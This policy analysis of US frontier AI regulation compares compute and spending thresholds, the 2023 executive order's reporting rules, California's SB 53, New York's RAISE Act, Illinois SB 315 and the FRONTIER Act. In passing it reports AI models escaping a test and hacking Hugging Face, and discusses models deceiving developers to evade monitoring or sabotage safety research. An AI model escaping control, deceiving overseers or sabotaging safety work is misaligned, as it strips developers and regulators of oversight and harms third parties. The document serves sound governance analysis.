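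There is less evidence on distillation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that distillation could keep developers below a threshold, but the compute it saves varies with the task and the models. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their calculation because the compute used in the final run could misrepresent what went into them. Unlike a new algorithm, distillation needs a stronger model to copy. If that model's developer is covered by the rules, a regulator may at least learn of a dangerous capability before the copies appear.

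### Harmless models above the threshold

The number of models above 10^26 operations is growing quickly. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, found two public models above it in April 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identified the first as Grok 3, released that February. Both made forecasts:

| Forecast | By | Central estimate | Range |
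|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Start of 2027 | About 30 | 10 to 80 |
| Kumar and Manning | End of 2028 | 81 | 45 to 148 |
| Epoch AI | Start of 2030 | 235 | 61 to 528 |

Kumar and Manning projected the total computing power available for AI, assigned 30 to 40 per cent of it to training released models, and divided that share among large and small runs in the historical proportions. Epoch AI started from the likely budget of the largest run. The forecasts agree fairly well, but they rely on the same Epoch AI database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Developers' secrecy also makes the forecasts hard to check against the actual number.

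A law would probably regulate fewer companies than the number of models forecast, because one developer may release several models a year and some of the models will come from countries beyond the law's reach. But Epoch AI counted a base model and its later versions as one model, so a law that requires a report for each version would require more reports than the forecasts suggest.

Neither forecast estimates how many of the models will be harmless. The best example of needless coverage comes from the 2023 executive order, which set a lower threshold for biological models. Hooker noted that the protein model xTrimoPGLM exceeded this threshold sixfold but did not appear to pose a markedly different risk from earlier models. A developer could also have avoided the threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training set.

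Heim and Koessler gave several reasons for raising a threshold over time. Regulators may learn that models of a certain size are fairly safe, developers with less money may come within its range, and society may get better at withstanding attacks. Algorithmic progress is a reason to lower the threshold instead, but this would cover more models. By Kumar and Manning's central estimates, a threshold of 10^25 would cover 165 models by the end of 2028, about twice as many as a threshold of 10^26. A threshold lowered to match a sixfold yearly improvement in algorithms since 2023 would now be near 5×10^23. Epoch AI had already found at least 324 models above 10^23 by May 2025, most of which presumably endanger nobody.

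So compute seems a reasonable way to find developers who are entering unfamiliar territory, but a poor way to find everyone with a dangerous model. That supports using it to trigger reports and tests much more than it supports banning a run, or declaring a smaller one safe, based on compute alone.

### A threshold that moves with the frontier

One way to stop the number of covered models from growing is to define the threshold relative to other models. Kumar and Manning considered a rule that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. Their median forecast was that it would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. Hooker proposed ranking each year's models on an index of several risk measures and examining the top 5 to 10 per cent.

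The largest known run, Grok 4, used about 5×10^26 operations, so the one-tenth rule would put the threshold at 5×10^25. The threshold would rise above today's fixed one of 10^26 once somebody trained a model with more than 10^27 operations. The rule would keep regulators' workload manageable, but a dangerous model could fall below the threshold when a competitor trained a bigger one. Developers would also find it harder to plan, since a rival's secret run could change their legal position. A government could reduce that problem by publishing a fixed threshold each year, based on the runs it knew about.

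### Testing capabilities directly

The obvious way to find out whether a model could help someone build a weapon is to test it. The Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, wants Congress to have CAISI write a definition based on capabilities relevant to the risks. Such a definition could cover an efficient small model and leave out a large one without worrying abilities.

A law triggered by test results would start too late to protect a model's weights during training, because nobody can test a model before it exists. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that it would also give companies a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, since finding one would bring them under regulation. A government could require the tests, but it would then need another rule to decide which companies must have their models tested.

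"Effective compute" is a compromise that adjusts the number of operations for the quality of the algorithms. In principle, a run with 2×10^25 operations and algorithms six times better than the baseline would count as 1.2×10^26. Heim and Koessler considered this a better guide to risk but much harder to measure. The range that Ho and colleagues found, from 1 to 50, illustrates the difficulty, and a developer's lawyers could dispute the adjustment for years.

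### Regulating the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the companies at the frontier, mostly without trying to determine which models are dangerous. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They wrote the proposal before Ball joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

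They argue that companies change more slowly than models, and that some dangers don't belong to any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its security. It might run hundreds of small models as one system, each trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations. Duties on the whole company can cover these cases. They also avoid disputes about when an update becomes a new model, because the company could report at regular intervals on everything it trains, stores or offers to the public.

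The proposal would treat some developers quite differently than the FRONTIER Act does. The bill leaves the hypothetical research laboratory with $12 billion in spending and no revenue in its lowest tier, while the proposal would subject it to the full company-wide duties. Splitting the laboratory into a dozen subsidiaries probably wouldn't help it avoid those duties, since courts and regulators can already treat companies under common control as one.

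The hardest objection to answer seems to be that dangerous capabilities may become cheap. A company that spends $50 million distilling a frontier model would be far below the spending test. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer for dangerous models behind the frontier. They argue that the leading companies would still need special rules, and that society should invest heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack. This is reasonable, but a spending test can still miss dangerous models behind the frontier, as a compute threshold can.

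Revenue is a weaker test of danger than research spending, because it measures sales. It gives some indication of how many people would suffer if a popular model failed, and it helps to identify who can afford an audit. However, it misses companies like the hypothetical laboratory, and a start-up may release a dangerous model before its first sale.

### Combining the tests

Researchers have not settled on a single measure. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) found that some favoured compute thresholds, some rejected them, and some would accept them only alongside other measures. It suggests basing thresholds on compute and test results together.

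As with the FRONTIER Act's two money tests, requiring developers to meet both a compute threshold and a spending threshold excludes more harmless developers, while requiring them to meet either one catches more dangerous ones. The upper tiers in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act require both, so they mainly prevent needless coverage. Neither law provides a way to cover a developer whose small model performs alarmingly well in tests.

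Using the measures in sequence avoids some of this. Regulators could use compute or planned spending to decide who must notify the government and run tests, since both are known before training. The test results could then determine which safeguards are required, and developers could face further duties after release depending on the number of users. A separate power to designate smaller models based on test results would cover some of the dangerous models that the thresholds miss. The objection is that this system would be complex and would give officials discretion, so a developer below every numerical threshold could no longer be sure it was exempt.

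### Who can change the numbers

Any of these numbers will go out of date. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that a legal threshold must be changeable. It gives the example of pre-training compute, an early focus that became less relevant as reinforcement learning and inference grew. The laws and bills differ on who can change the threshold and in which direction.

| Measure | Who can change the compute threshold | Direction | Review |
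|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Department official, by regulation | Up only | At least every two years |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 | Congress | Either | Left to Congress |
| SB 53 | California legislature, after an agency's recommendations | Either | Yearly |
| EU AI Act | European Commission, by delegated act | Either | As needed |

The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the compute threshold but not lower it. The Under Secretary would have to publish the result of each review with reasons, and an increase would take effect no sooner than 180 days after the final regulation is published. The bill's stated aim is to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leave out the rest. Reviews would have to consider advances in algorithmic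 efficiency, even though these are the main reason to lower the threshold. If efficiency improved sixfold each year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of 36 in the two years between reviews.

The one-way power sensibly stops an agency from extending its own reach to small companies that Congress never meant to regulate. Investors can also be confident that a change of policy at the Commerce Department won't catch a start-up below the threshold. But covering a newly dangerous class of smaller models would take an act of Congress.

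Under the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, only Congress could raise or lower the compute threshold. This would give developers more certainty, but even an uncontroversial increase would have to compete for legislative time. California's legislators at least receive regular advice on whether to change the state's threshold, although they can ignore it. The European Commission can change its threshold fastest, and the Center for Data Innovation notes that the Commission's power to do so explicitly refers to algorithmic and hardware efficiency.

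To keep some of that speed while limiting officials' discretion, a law could let them lower the threshold only as far as a fixed floor, such as 10^25 operations. Alternatively, it could make each reduction expire after a year unless the legislature votes to keep it.

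## Requiring developers to report training runs to government

The lightest duty a law can impose on the developers it covers is to tell the government about large training runs they are planning or carrying out. Developers remain free to train whatever they want. The United States imposed such a duty for about a year, under the 2023 executive order that introduced the 10^26 threshold. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, called the order the only binding federal regulation aimed specifically at frontier AI development. Britain has no equivalent, so AISI learns about a run only if the developer chooses to mention it.

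### What the executive order required

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The Biden Administration defined this as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security. Its examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards to stop customers from using those abilities. In practice, the department had to use the compute threshold to identify most of the companies before training.

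These companies had to report on:

- their current and planned training, and how they protected the training process from intruders
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company protected them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to bring out a model's flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the company had done in response

The order told the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency within Commerce, to write guidance for the tests. Until that guidance was ready, companies had to report the results of any red-team testing they had done on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence events, and models' ability to copy themselves. But as Hastings-Woodhouse points out, the order did not require companies to run particular tests. A company that had not tested whether its model could help with biological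 weapons could truthfully report that it had no results.

Anyone who acquired, built or owned a large computing cluster, a group of linked machines that can work together on one training run, also had to report its location and total computing power, even if they never trained a model. The interim definition required the machines to be in a single data centre, with connections faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical speed of 10^20 operations per second. Connection speed matters because chips constantly exchange results during training, so poorly linked chips are far less useful.

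A cluster at this limit could in theory complete 10^26 operations in under 12 days, or in about 46 days at 25 per cent utilisation. The Future of Life Institute's *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024) suggested that 10^19 operations per second might be a better limit, because a cluster of that size could carry out a covered run in roughly a quarter of a year. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, has a good point, because a company with half the reportable computing power could have trained a reportable model by taking twice as long.

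### A Korean War law as the legal basis

There was no statute on training runs, so the order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry to supply what national defence needs. Section 705 of the Act allows the president to demand reports and records from anyone, inspect premises and take sworn testimony, where this is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to administer the Act. Bullock (2024) noted in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, that companies could face civil and criminal penalties for refusing. Officials had mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys of an industry, including one of AI in 1994, and requiring reports indefinitely was new.

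Critics argued that it was also unlawful. Mehra (2025) made this case in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University. The Act defines national defence by listing programmes such as military and energy production, homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. Its main provisions are meant to keep essential goods available, and presidents have mostly used it for shortages of physical goods, such as ventilators during the pandemic. Mehra argued that collecting safety information about AI has no connection to those goals, because the order dealt with speculative future threats and social problems like job losses.

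Part of this argument looks weak, because Mehra attributes to the reporting duties several aims, including preventing discrimination and labelling AI-generated content, that come from the order's general statements of policy. Section 4.2 gives a narrower purpose, to ensure that safe and reliable AI remains available, including for national defence and critical infrastructure. Bullock adds that nothing in the Act forbids continuous surveys, and that presidents of both parties have used it for matters far from weapons production, such as supplying natural gas to California in 2000 and 2001. Bullock seems to have the better case on the wording alone, but no court ruled on the question before the order ended. A challenge would probably have had to come from one of the companies covered, and the leading ones showed no interest in bringing one.

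Using the Defense Production Act also drew political opposition. At a budget hearing in June 2024, Representative Jay Obernolte told the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, that Congress had meant the Act for wartime procurement, according to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024). Two years later he introduced the FRONTIER Act, which contains reporting duties of its own, so he probably objected mainly to the legal route. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) supported the reports but urged Congress to authorise them explicitly, which would have settled the legal argument and made the duty harder for the next president to remove.

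### The proposed rule of September 2024

On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, Commerce sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning covered models. Raimondo announced the same day that the government would use the Defense Production Act to get advance notice of large runs, as *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government* (2024) reported. In September, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a proposal in the Federal Register (2024) to replace the survey with a permanent rule.

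Under the proposal, a company would email BIS by 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October each year if it was carrying out a covered run or acquiring a covered cluster, or planned to do so within six months. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have:

- 30 days to answer them
- 14 days to correct an incomplete notification or answer
- 7 days to clarify an answer, with the option to ask for more time

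The questions would cover the subjects in the executive order, but BIS could add others about safety, reliability or national security. A company that stopped all reportable activities would still have to confirm this to BIS for seven consecutive quarters.

The six-month forecast gives officials plenty of warning of runs planned well ahead. A company that intends to start a run on 1 September must notify BIS by 15 April, and the answers could arrive before the summer. But if a company decides on 20 April to start a 47-day run on 1 May, the run will end in mid-June, the notification is not due until 15 July, and the first answers about security may not arrive until mid-August. Requiring notice a fixed number of days before a run starts would close this gap, but it would also prevent companies from starting runs on short notice.

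BIS also raised the minimum connection speed for reportable clusters to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the requirement that all the machines be in one data centre, so an owner could no longer avoid reporting by spreading a linked cluster over several sites. It did not specify a number format for measuring computing speed, although counting 8-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic would halve the number of H100 chips needed to reach the reporting threshold, to about 50,000.

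The model threshold applied to any "training run" above 10^26 operations, a term defined to include both pre-training and fine-tuning. The proposal did not specify whether to add the stages together. The model in the earlier example, which uses 7.2×10^25 operations in pre-training and 3.6×10^25 in reinforcement learning, would be reportable if the stages count as one run but not if they count as two. CCIA (2024), a trade association for computer, internet and telecommunications companies, complained that the term was unclear and asked for a list of activities that would not count.

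### The burden on companies

BIS expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies, all well-resourced, which would together spend 5,000 hours a year complying. With 15 companies, each would spend about 333 hours a year, or 83 hours per quarterly report. With five, each would spend 1,000 hours a year.

CCIA wrote that 333 hours "vastly underestimates" the work. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce surveyed its members and said the same in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). It said a report would need input from lawyers and from the people who run the computing infrastructure, build the models, test them and forecast customers' demand. Neither group offered its own estimate. If the work took ten times the official average for 15 companies and staff cost $300 an hour, each company would pay about $1 million a year.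 That is less than half a per cent of the $225 million that a run of 10^26 operations costs in the earlier example. The larger burden may be the time that reporting takes from a few specialists during a run.

Most of the companies' requests were about timing. The Chamber wanted yearly reports, while CCIA wanted them once or twice a year, with 60 days to answer follow-up questions. According to Bullock, Anthropic asked for reports twice a year and more time to respond, and OpenAI asked BIS to collect only standardised information relevant to national security. Neither developer objected to mandatory reporting itself. Reporting twice a year would save work, but if companies forecast only six months ahead and gave no other notice, they could plan and finish a run between reports.

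Other groups opposed the rule more broadly. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian advocacy group, called on BIS to withdraw it, arguing that it could stifle innovation and endanger companies' confidential information. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, Omaar (2024) warned that compute thresholds could miss capable models and burden open-source projects. Few open-source projects could afford a run large enough to require reporting, although a company that trained an open-weight model at that scale would have to report it.

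### What supporters wanted to add

Supporters of the rule thought the reports would give the government too little information. The Future of Life Institute wanted companies to disclose unexpected dangerous abilities within a week. Palisade Research proposed five days for major improvements that posed an imminent security risk. Either deadline would help, because a model can gain an important ability between quarterly reports. But it is difficult to define the trigger narrowly enough that companies don't have to report every good benchmark score.

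The institute also asked for the raw results of red-team tests, along with anonymous profiles of the testers. It gave the example of 100 biologists who find that a model makes it 10 per cent easier, on average, to obtain a biological weapon. Ten of them might have got a 20 per cent improvement and another ten none. An official who read only a one-line summary would not learn that the model had helped some testers more than others, or whether the testers knew much about weapons.

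Both groups wanted a confidential way for a company's employees to contact BIS, in case the official report was misleading. Palisade also proposed quarterly interviews with staff from several teams, forecasts of when dangerous abilities might appear, and a short summary that non-experts could understand. Interviews would be an easy way to check a report whose author has an interest in making the model look safe, but BIS would need staff who can recognise an evasive technical answer.

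### What companies reported before the revocation

The Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) stated that, under the order, developers had told the department about their red-team results, their large clusters and their plans to train powerful models. It did not name the companies, count the reports or describe any decisions officials made because of them, so it is hard to judge whether the system was useful. BIS noted in the proposed rule that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", so the 2024 reports on models above it probably dealt mainly with future runs.

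President Trump rescinded the order through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. This ended the instruction to collect reports, less than a year after the first survey. Grok 3, the first public model known to exceed the threshold, came out in February 2025.

BIS never finalised its rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), and a public tracker of federal regulations lists no final version. The revocation did not change section 705, so another president could try something similar if the section is in force at the time. That depends on Congress, which has to renew the Act periodically and has let it lapse before, in 1990.

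The Trump Administration has not rejected reporting altogether. In December 2025, Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, directed the head of the Federal Communications Commission to start a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models.

### What officials gain from early notice

Officials can learn from a report filed before training that the run exists and how the company plans to protect the model's weights, but not what the model will be able to do. Knowing that the run exists matters most when the company intends to keep the model for internal use and may never describe it in public. Seeing the security plan before training leaves time to improve it. A document published at release comes too late for this, and a company would be unwise to publish the details of its security anyway.

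Early notice also gives government testers time to prepare. If BIS learns in April that a company will start a run in September, the testers can arrange secure computers and recruit biologists before there is a model to test. Together, reports from several companies would show how fast the industry is growing, which could help Commerce revise the threshold.

Without a power to act, officials can do little if a company ignores their advice. If a company's answers show that too many employees can copy the weights, BIS can ask more questions, and the government can offer to brief the company on the foreign hackers likely to target it. Agencies can also refuse to buy the finished model, and the proposed rule said the government would use the reports to judge which models were secure enough for defence work. But section 705 is a power to gather information, and nothing in the proposed rule would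 have let BIS delay the run or order better security, so a company with poor security and no government customers could continue the run without fixing it.

A reporting requirement may still be a reasonable place to start. Bullock argues that regulators need experience to know which information to collect and what it means, and that the rule would have let BIS gain that experience. An agency that has read two years of reports would probably write better safety requirements than one starting from nothing. The argument is weaker if dangerous models arrive before the agency has learned enough to ask for stronger powers.

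### The risk of holding the files

One government office would hold reports describing every leading American developer's security, cluster locations and tests for dangerous abilities. That office might be an easier target for a foreign intelligence service than any of the companies. BIS described the information as "extremely sensitive" but proposed that companies send their notifications by email. CCIA asked BIS to use a more secure method, publish security procedures and limit the amount of data collected.

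CCIA and the Chamber also worried that the reports could be disclosed through legal channels. The Defense Production Act forbids officials to publish the information unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defence, but the two groups wanted BIS to add an explicit exemption from freedom-of-information requests. Holmes (2024), in *AI disclosures*, had already requested the reports from Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. If the reports stay secret, however, outsiders can't check whether the companies answered honestly or whether the government used the answers.

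Companies could leave much less for a spy to steal from the government by sending it only a short notice with the date, the planned number of operations and a contact person. The detailed security plans and test results could stay on the company's premises, where officials with the right clearance would read them. Section 705 already allows inspections of records and premises. However, officials would find it harder to compare companies or return to an old report after an incident. The company would have to keep the records unaltered, and the law would need a penalty for destroying them.

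## Requiring published safety plans, incident reports and audits

The 2023 executive order relied on confidential reports to the government. Since 2025, American lawmakers have mostly preferred public disclosure. Each developer writes a safety framework, a plan for finding and limiting catastrophic risks from its models. It must publish the plan online and is breaking the law if it doesn't follow it. Officials don't have to decide what a safe model looks like, which suits governments with few AI experts. But a company can write itself a plan that is easy to follow.

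### Three state laws from one template

SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), has applied since January 2026. New York's governor signed the amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate) on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois is the third state with such a law. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, despite the Trump Administration's strong opposition to state laws on AI developers. SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, copies much of SB 53 word for word.

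| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Published safety framework | Large developers | Large developers | Large developers |
| Public report on each released model | All frontier developers | All frontier developers | All frontier developers |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on a schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the state agrees to | Every three months, or on a schedule the state agrees to |
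| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration with the state | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | No | Yes |

New York and Illinois use the same compute and revenue tests as SB 53. All three laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. Property damage doesn't include a fall in a company's share price.

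Under the California law, a framework must describe how the company:

- sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and tests whether a model has reached them
- reduces the risks that those tests reveal
- reviews the results before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company
- uses outsiders to assess the risks and the safeguards
- protects unreleased weights from theft, including by its own staff
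- responds to serious incidents
- manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight

The plan must also cover industry standards, internal governance and how the company updates the plan. But the law doesn't set the thresholds. One company could promise to withhold any model that makes a biological attack twice as easy, another could choose ten times, and both would comply. New York's version requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, while California's requires only a description of how they approach it. The stricter wording might help New York's attorney general challenge a very vague plan.

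A company can also change its plan. It must review the plan at least once a year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. Read literally, this lets a company drop a promise, release a model the next day that would have broken it, and tell the public a month later. Requiring companies to publish changes before they take effect would fix this with almost no extra work.

Developers must publish a transparency report on each model no later than its release. The standard report contains only basic details, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and of what outside evaluators did. They can include all this in a system card, the technical document that companies often publish with a new model. Illinois also asks for the summaries in a machine-readable format.

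A company does not have to publish a transparency report on a model that it never lets outsiders use. The quarterly summaries of risk from internal use partly fill this gap, but companies send them to the state in confidence. The laws require a summary of "any assessment", so a company can send a summary of a shallow one.

### Which incidents count

The three states define a "critical safety incident" in the same way. It can be any of the following:

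- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

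A foreign intelligence service could therefore steal the weights of the world's most capable model, and the developer would not have to report the theft until somebody was hurt. This is a strange result for laws on frontier developers, since the risk of theft is one of the main reasons to start regulating before release.

The definition soon proved too narrow. OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). SB 53 did not cover the attack, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), and Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called this a mistake. The reason seems to be that, under the law's wording, a hack that injures nobody and costs less than $1 billion can only qualify as deception of the developer. OpenAI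 had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026 it said that California should amend the law to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

The reporting periods also start at different points. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so the developer can't postpone the deadline by investigating slowly. A report written in three days will often contain errors, but all three laws let developers amend their reports, which makes the shorter deadline easier to defend. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority.

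### Protecting employees who speak up

Employees may be the best source on whether a company follows its safety plan, because outsiders see only what the company decides to write down. SB 53 protects an employee who tells the state attorney general, a federal authority or a superior that the company has broken the law, or that its work poses a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the employee who made the report monthly and inform directors every quarter. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the disclosure contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure.

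These whistleblower rules only cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports criticism that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards. Other employees rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report violations of the law. That law probably protects an engineer outside the safety team who reports that the company is breaking its safety framework. It is much less likely to protect an engineer who reports that the framework is dangerously weak if the company is following it.

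Illinois uses the same narrow definition of a covered employee and doesn't copy California's burden of proof. New York's lawmakers removed whistleblower protections and audits before the final version, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

### The first year of SB 53

It is hard to tell how much SB 53 has changed what developers publish, because the leading ones were already publishing safety plans. California's legislators acknowledged this in the law's findings, but said that not every developer's reporting was consistent or sufficient. The main change is that developers can now be penalized for breaking their promises.

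An early test of SB 53 came in February 2026, when OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex with a safety report. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent behaviour such as deception or the sabotage of safety research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the model had reached the high-risk level and that OpenAI had released it without those safeguards (Fortune, 2026). If so, OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore SB 53. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It admitted that the wording was "ambiguous" but said it had tried to clarify the meaning in the safety report.

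The dispute shows that a rule is awkward to enforce when the regulated company wrote it. OpenAI explained what its promise meant in the same document that announced the model. Under SB 53, a company that makes a false statement about its compliance has a defence if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The law has no such defence for failing to follow the framework, so a court would have to decide what the ambiguous sentence required. A company's lawyers might conclude that shorter and vaguer frameworks are safer.

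California does not appear to have brought a case under the law. Only the attorney general can do so, and the office planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Hirst and Hossain in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. The number of incidents developers have reported is not yet public. The first anonymised totals, for incidents and for whistleblower reports, are due on 1 January 2027. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements the law will affect AI governance across the country and abroad. It will matter in New York and Illinois because courts there will interpret nearly the same wording.

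### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The FRONTIER Act would turn this template into federal law and add to it. Its duties would increase across the three tiers of developer, and most of the required documents would go to the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

The U.S. House of Representatives bill would require every frontier developer to publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. It would require risk assessments from all of them, while the states require them only from large developers. However, the bill refers to assessments made under a developer's safety framework, which developers in the bottom tier don't need to have, so they may have nothing to add. A company with a confidential customer, such as a defence agency, could send the report to Commerce first and publish it later. Any developer that redacts a document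 would have to give the Under Secretary the full version, whereas California only requires the developer to keep it for five years.

The federal bill is weaker than the state laws on false statements. It forbids developers from knowingly making inaccurate statements in a transparency report, while the state laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever they are made. A misleading blog post about catastrophic risk could therefore violate California's law but not the federal bill.

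Large developers would then have to publish and follow a safety framework. The Under Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to set minimum requirements for these frameworks. No official in California has this power. The bill omits the state laws' requirement that companies describe how they reduce risks, yet later refers to "such mitigation", which seems to be a drafting error. The minimum requirements could presumably fix this.

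Each year, large developers would also pay an independent auditor to check whether they had followed their frameworks. The auditor and the developer could not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee could not depend on the result. The developer would have to give the auditor the unredacted documents and access to staff and systems, but could insist that the auditor read the documents on the developer's premises and take no notes. The developer would publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. Illinois law will require a similar audit from 2028, which will also cover the law's publication duties.

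A large developer would also have to file a yearly disclosure statement and pay a fee before it could develop, deploy or operate a frontier model. Nobody would have to approve the statement, so this would be registration rather than a licence. The statement gives the company's name, offices, major owners and contact people. It contains nothing about training runs, so Commerce would not get the early notice of large runs that the 2024 reporting rule aimed to provide. New York and Illinois will require similar statements from 1 January 2027.

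Frontier developers in every tier would report critical safety incidents to the Under Secretary within 72 hours. The bill drops the requirement that a theft of weights or a loss of control hurt someone before it has to be reported, so the theft in the earlier example would be reportable at once. The Hugging Face attack would probably be reportable too, as a loss of control, although the bill doesn't define that term. Members of the public could also report incidents, and state attorneys general could sign up to receive the reports.

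Large developers would send the Under Secretary a summary of catastrophic risks from internal use every three months, unless they agreed on another schedule. An outside body would also examine these risks for the largest developers.

### Following the plan and having a good plan

The yearly audit can't reveal that a framework is too weak. Suppose a company promises to spend two weeks testing each model with 20 biologists before release. A compliance auditor checks the calendar, the contracts and the test records. If the biologists worked for two weeks, the company passes, even if that is far too short to discover what the model can do. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the audits in Illinois work this way, confirming that companies meet their own standards.

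Compliance audits are still useful because they would catch a company that skipped the tests, and they use methods that accountants and security auditors already know. They also require more judgement than it might seem. For example, an auditor reviewing the release of GPT-5.3-Codex would have had to decide what OpenAI's ambiguous framework meant.

For very large developers, the FRONTIER Act adds a second check by an independent verification organisation (IVO), which the Under Secretary would license. The IVO would judge whether the framework, the company's governance and its safeguards are adequate, including for internal use. It would choose how often to report, but at least every six months. After each report:

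- the developer has 14 days to tell the IVO what it has done or will do about the recommendations
- the IVO then has 7 days to give its opinion on whether that is enough
- the developer must publish a redacted version of the report, and send its own response to the Under Secretary, within 30 days of receiving the report

The bill defines risk mitigation as adequate if it makes a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits a year, and there is a 0.1 per cent chance each year that it contributes to a disaster costing $10 trillion. The average yearly loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. With a 1 per cent chance, the average loss is $100 billion, and it fails. The result depends on distinguishing a 0.1 per cent chance from a 1 per cent chance of a kind of event that has never happened,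 and no existing test can do that reliably. Like any cost-benefit test, the definition also allows a more useful model to be more dangerous, which people living near the disaster may not accept.

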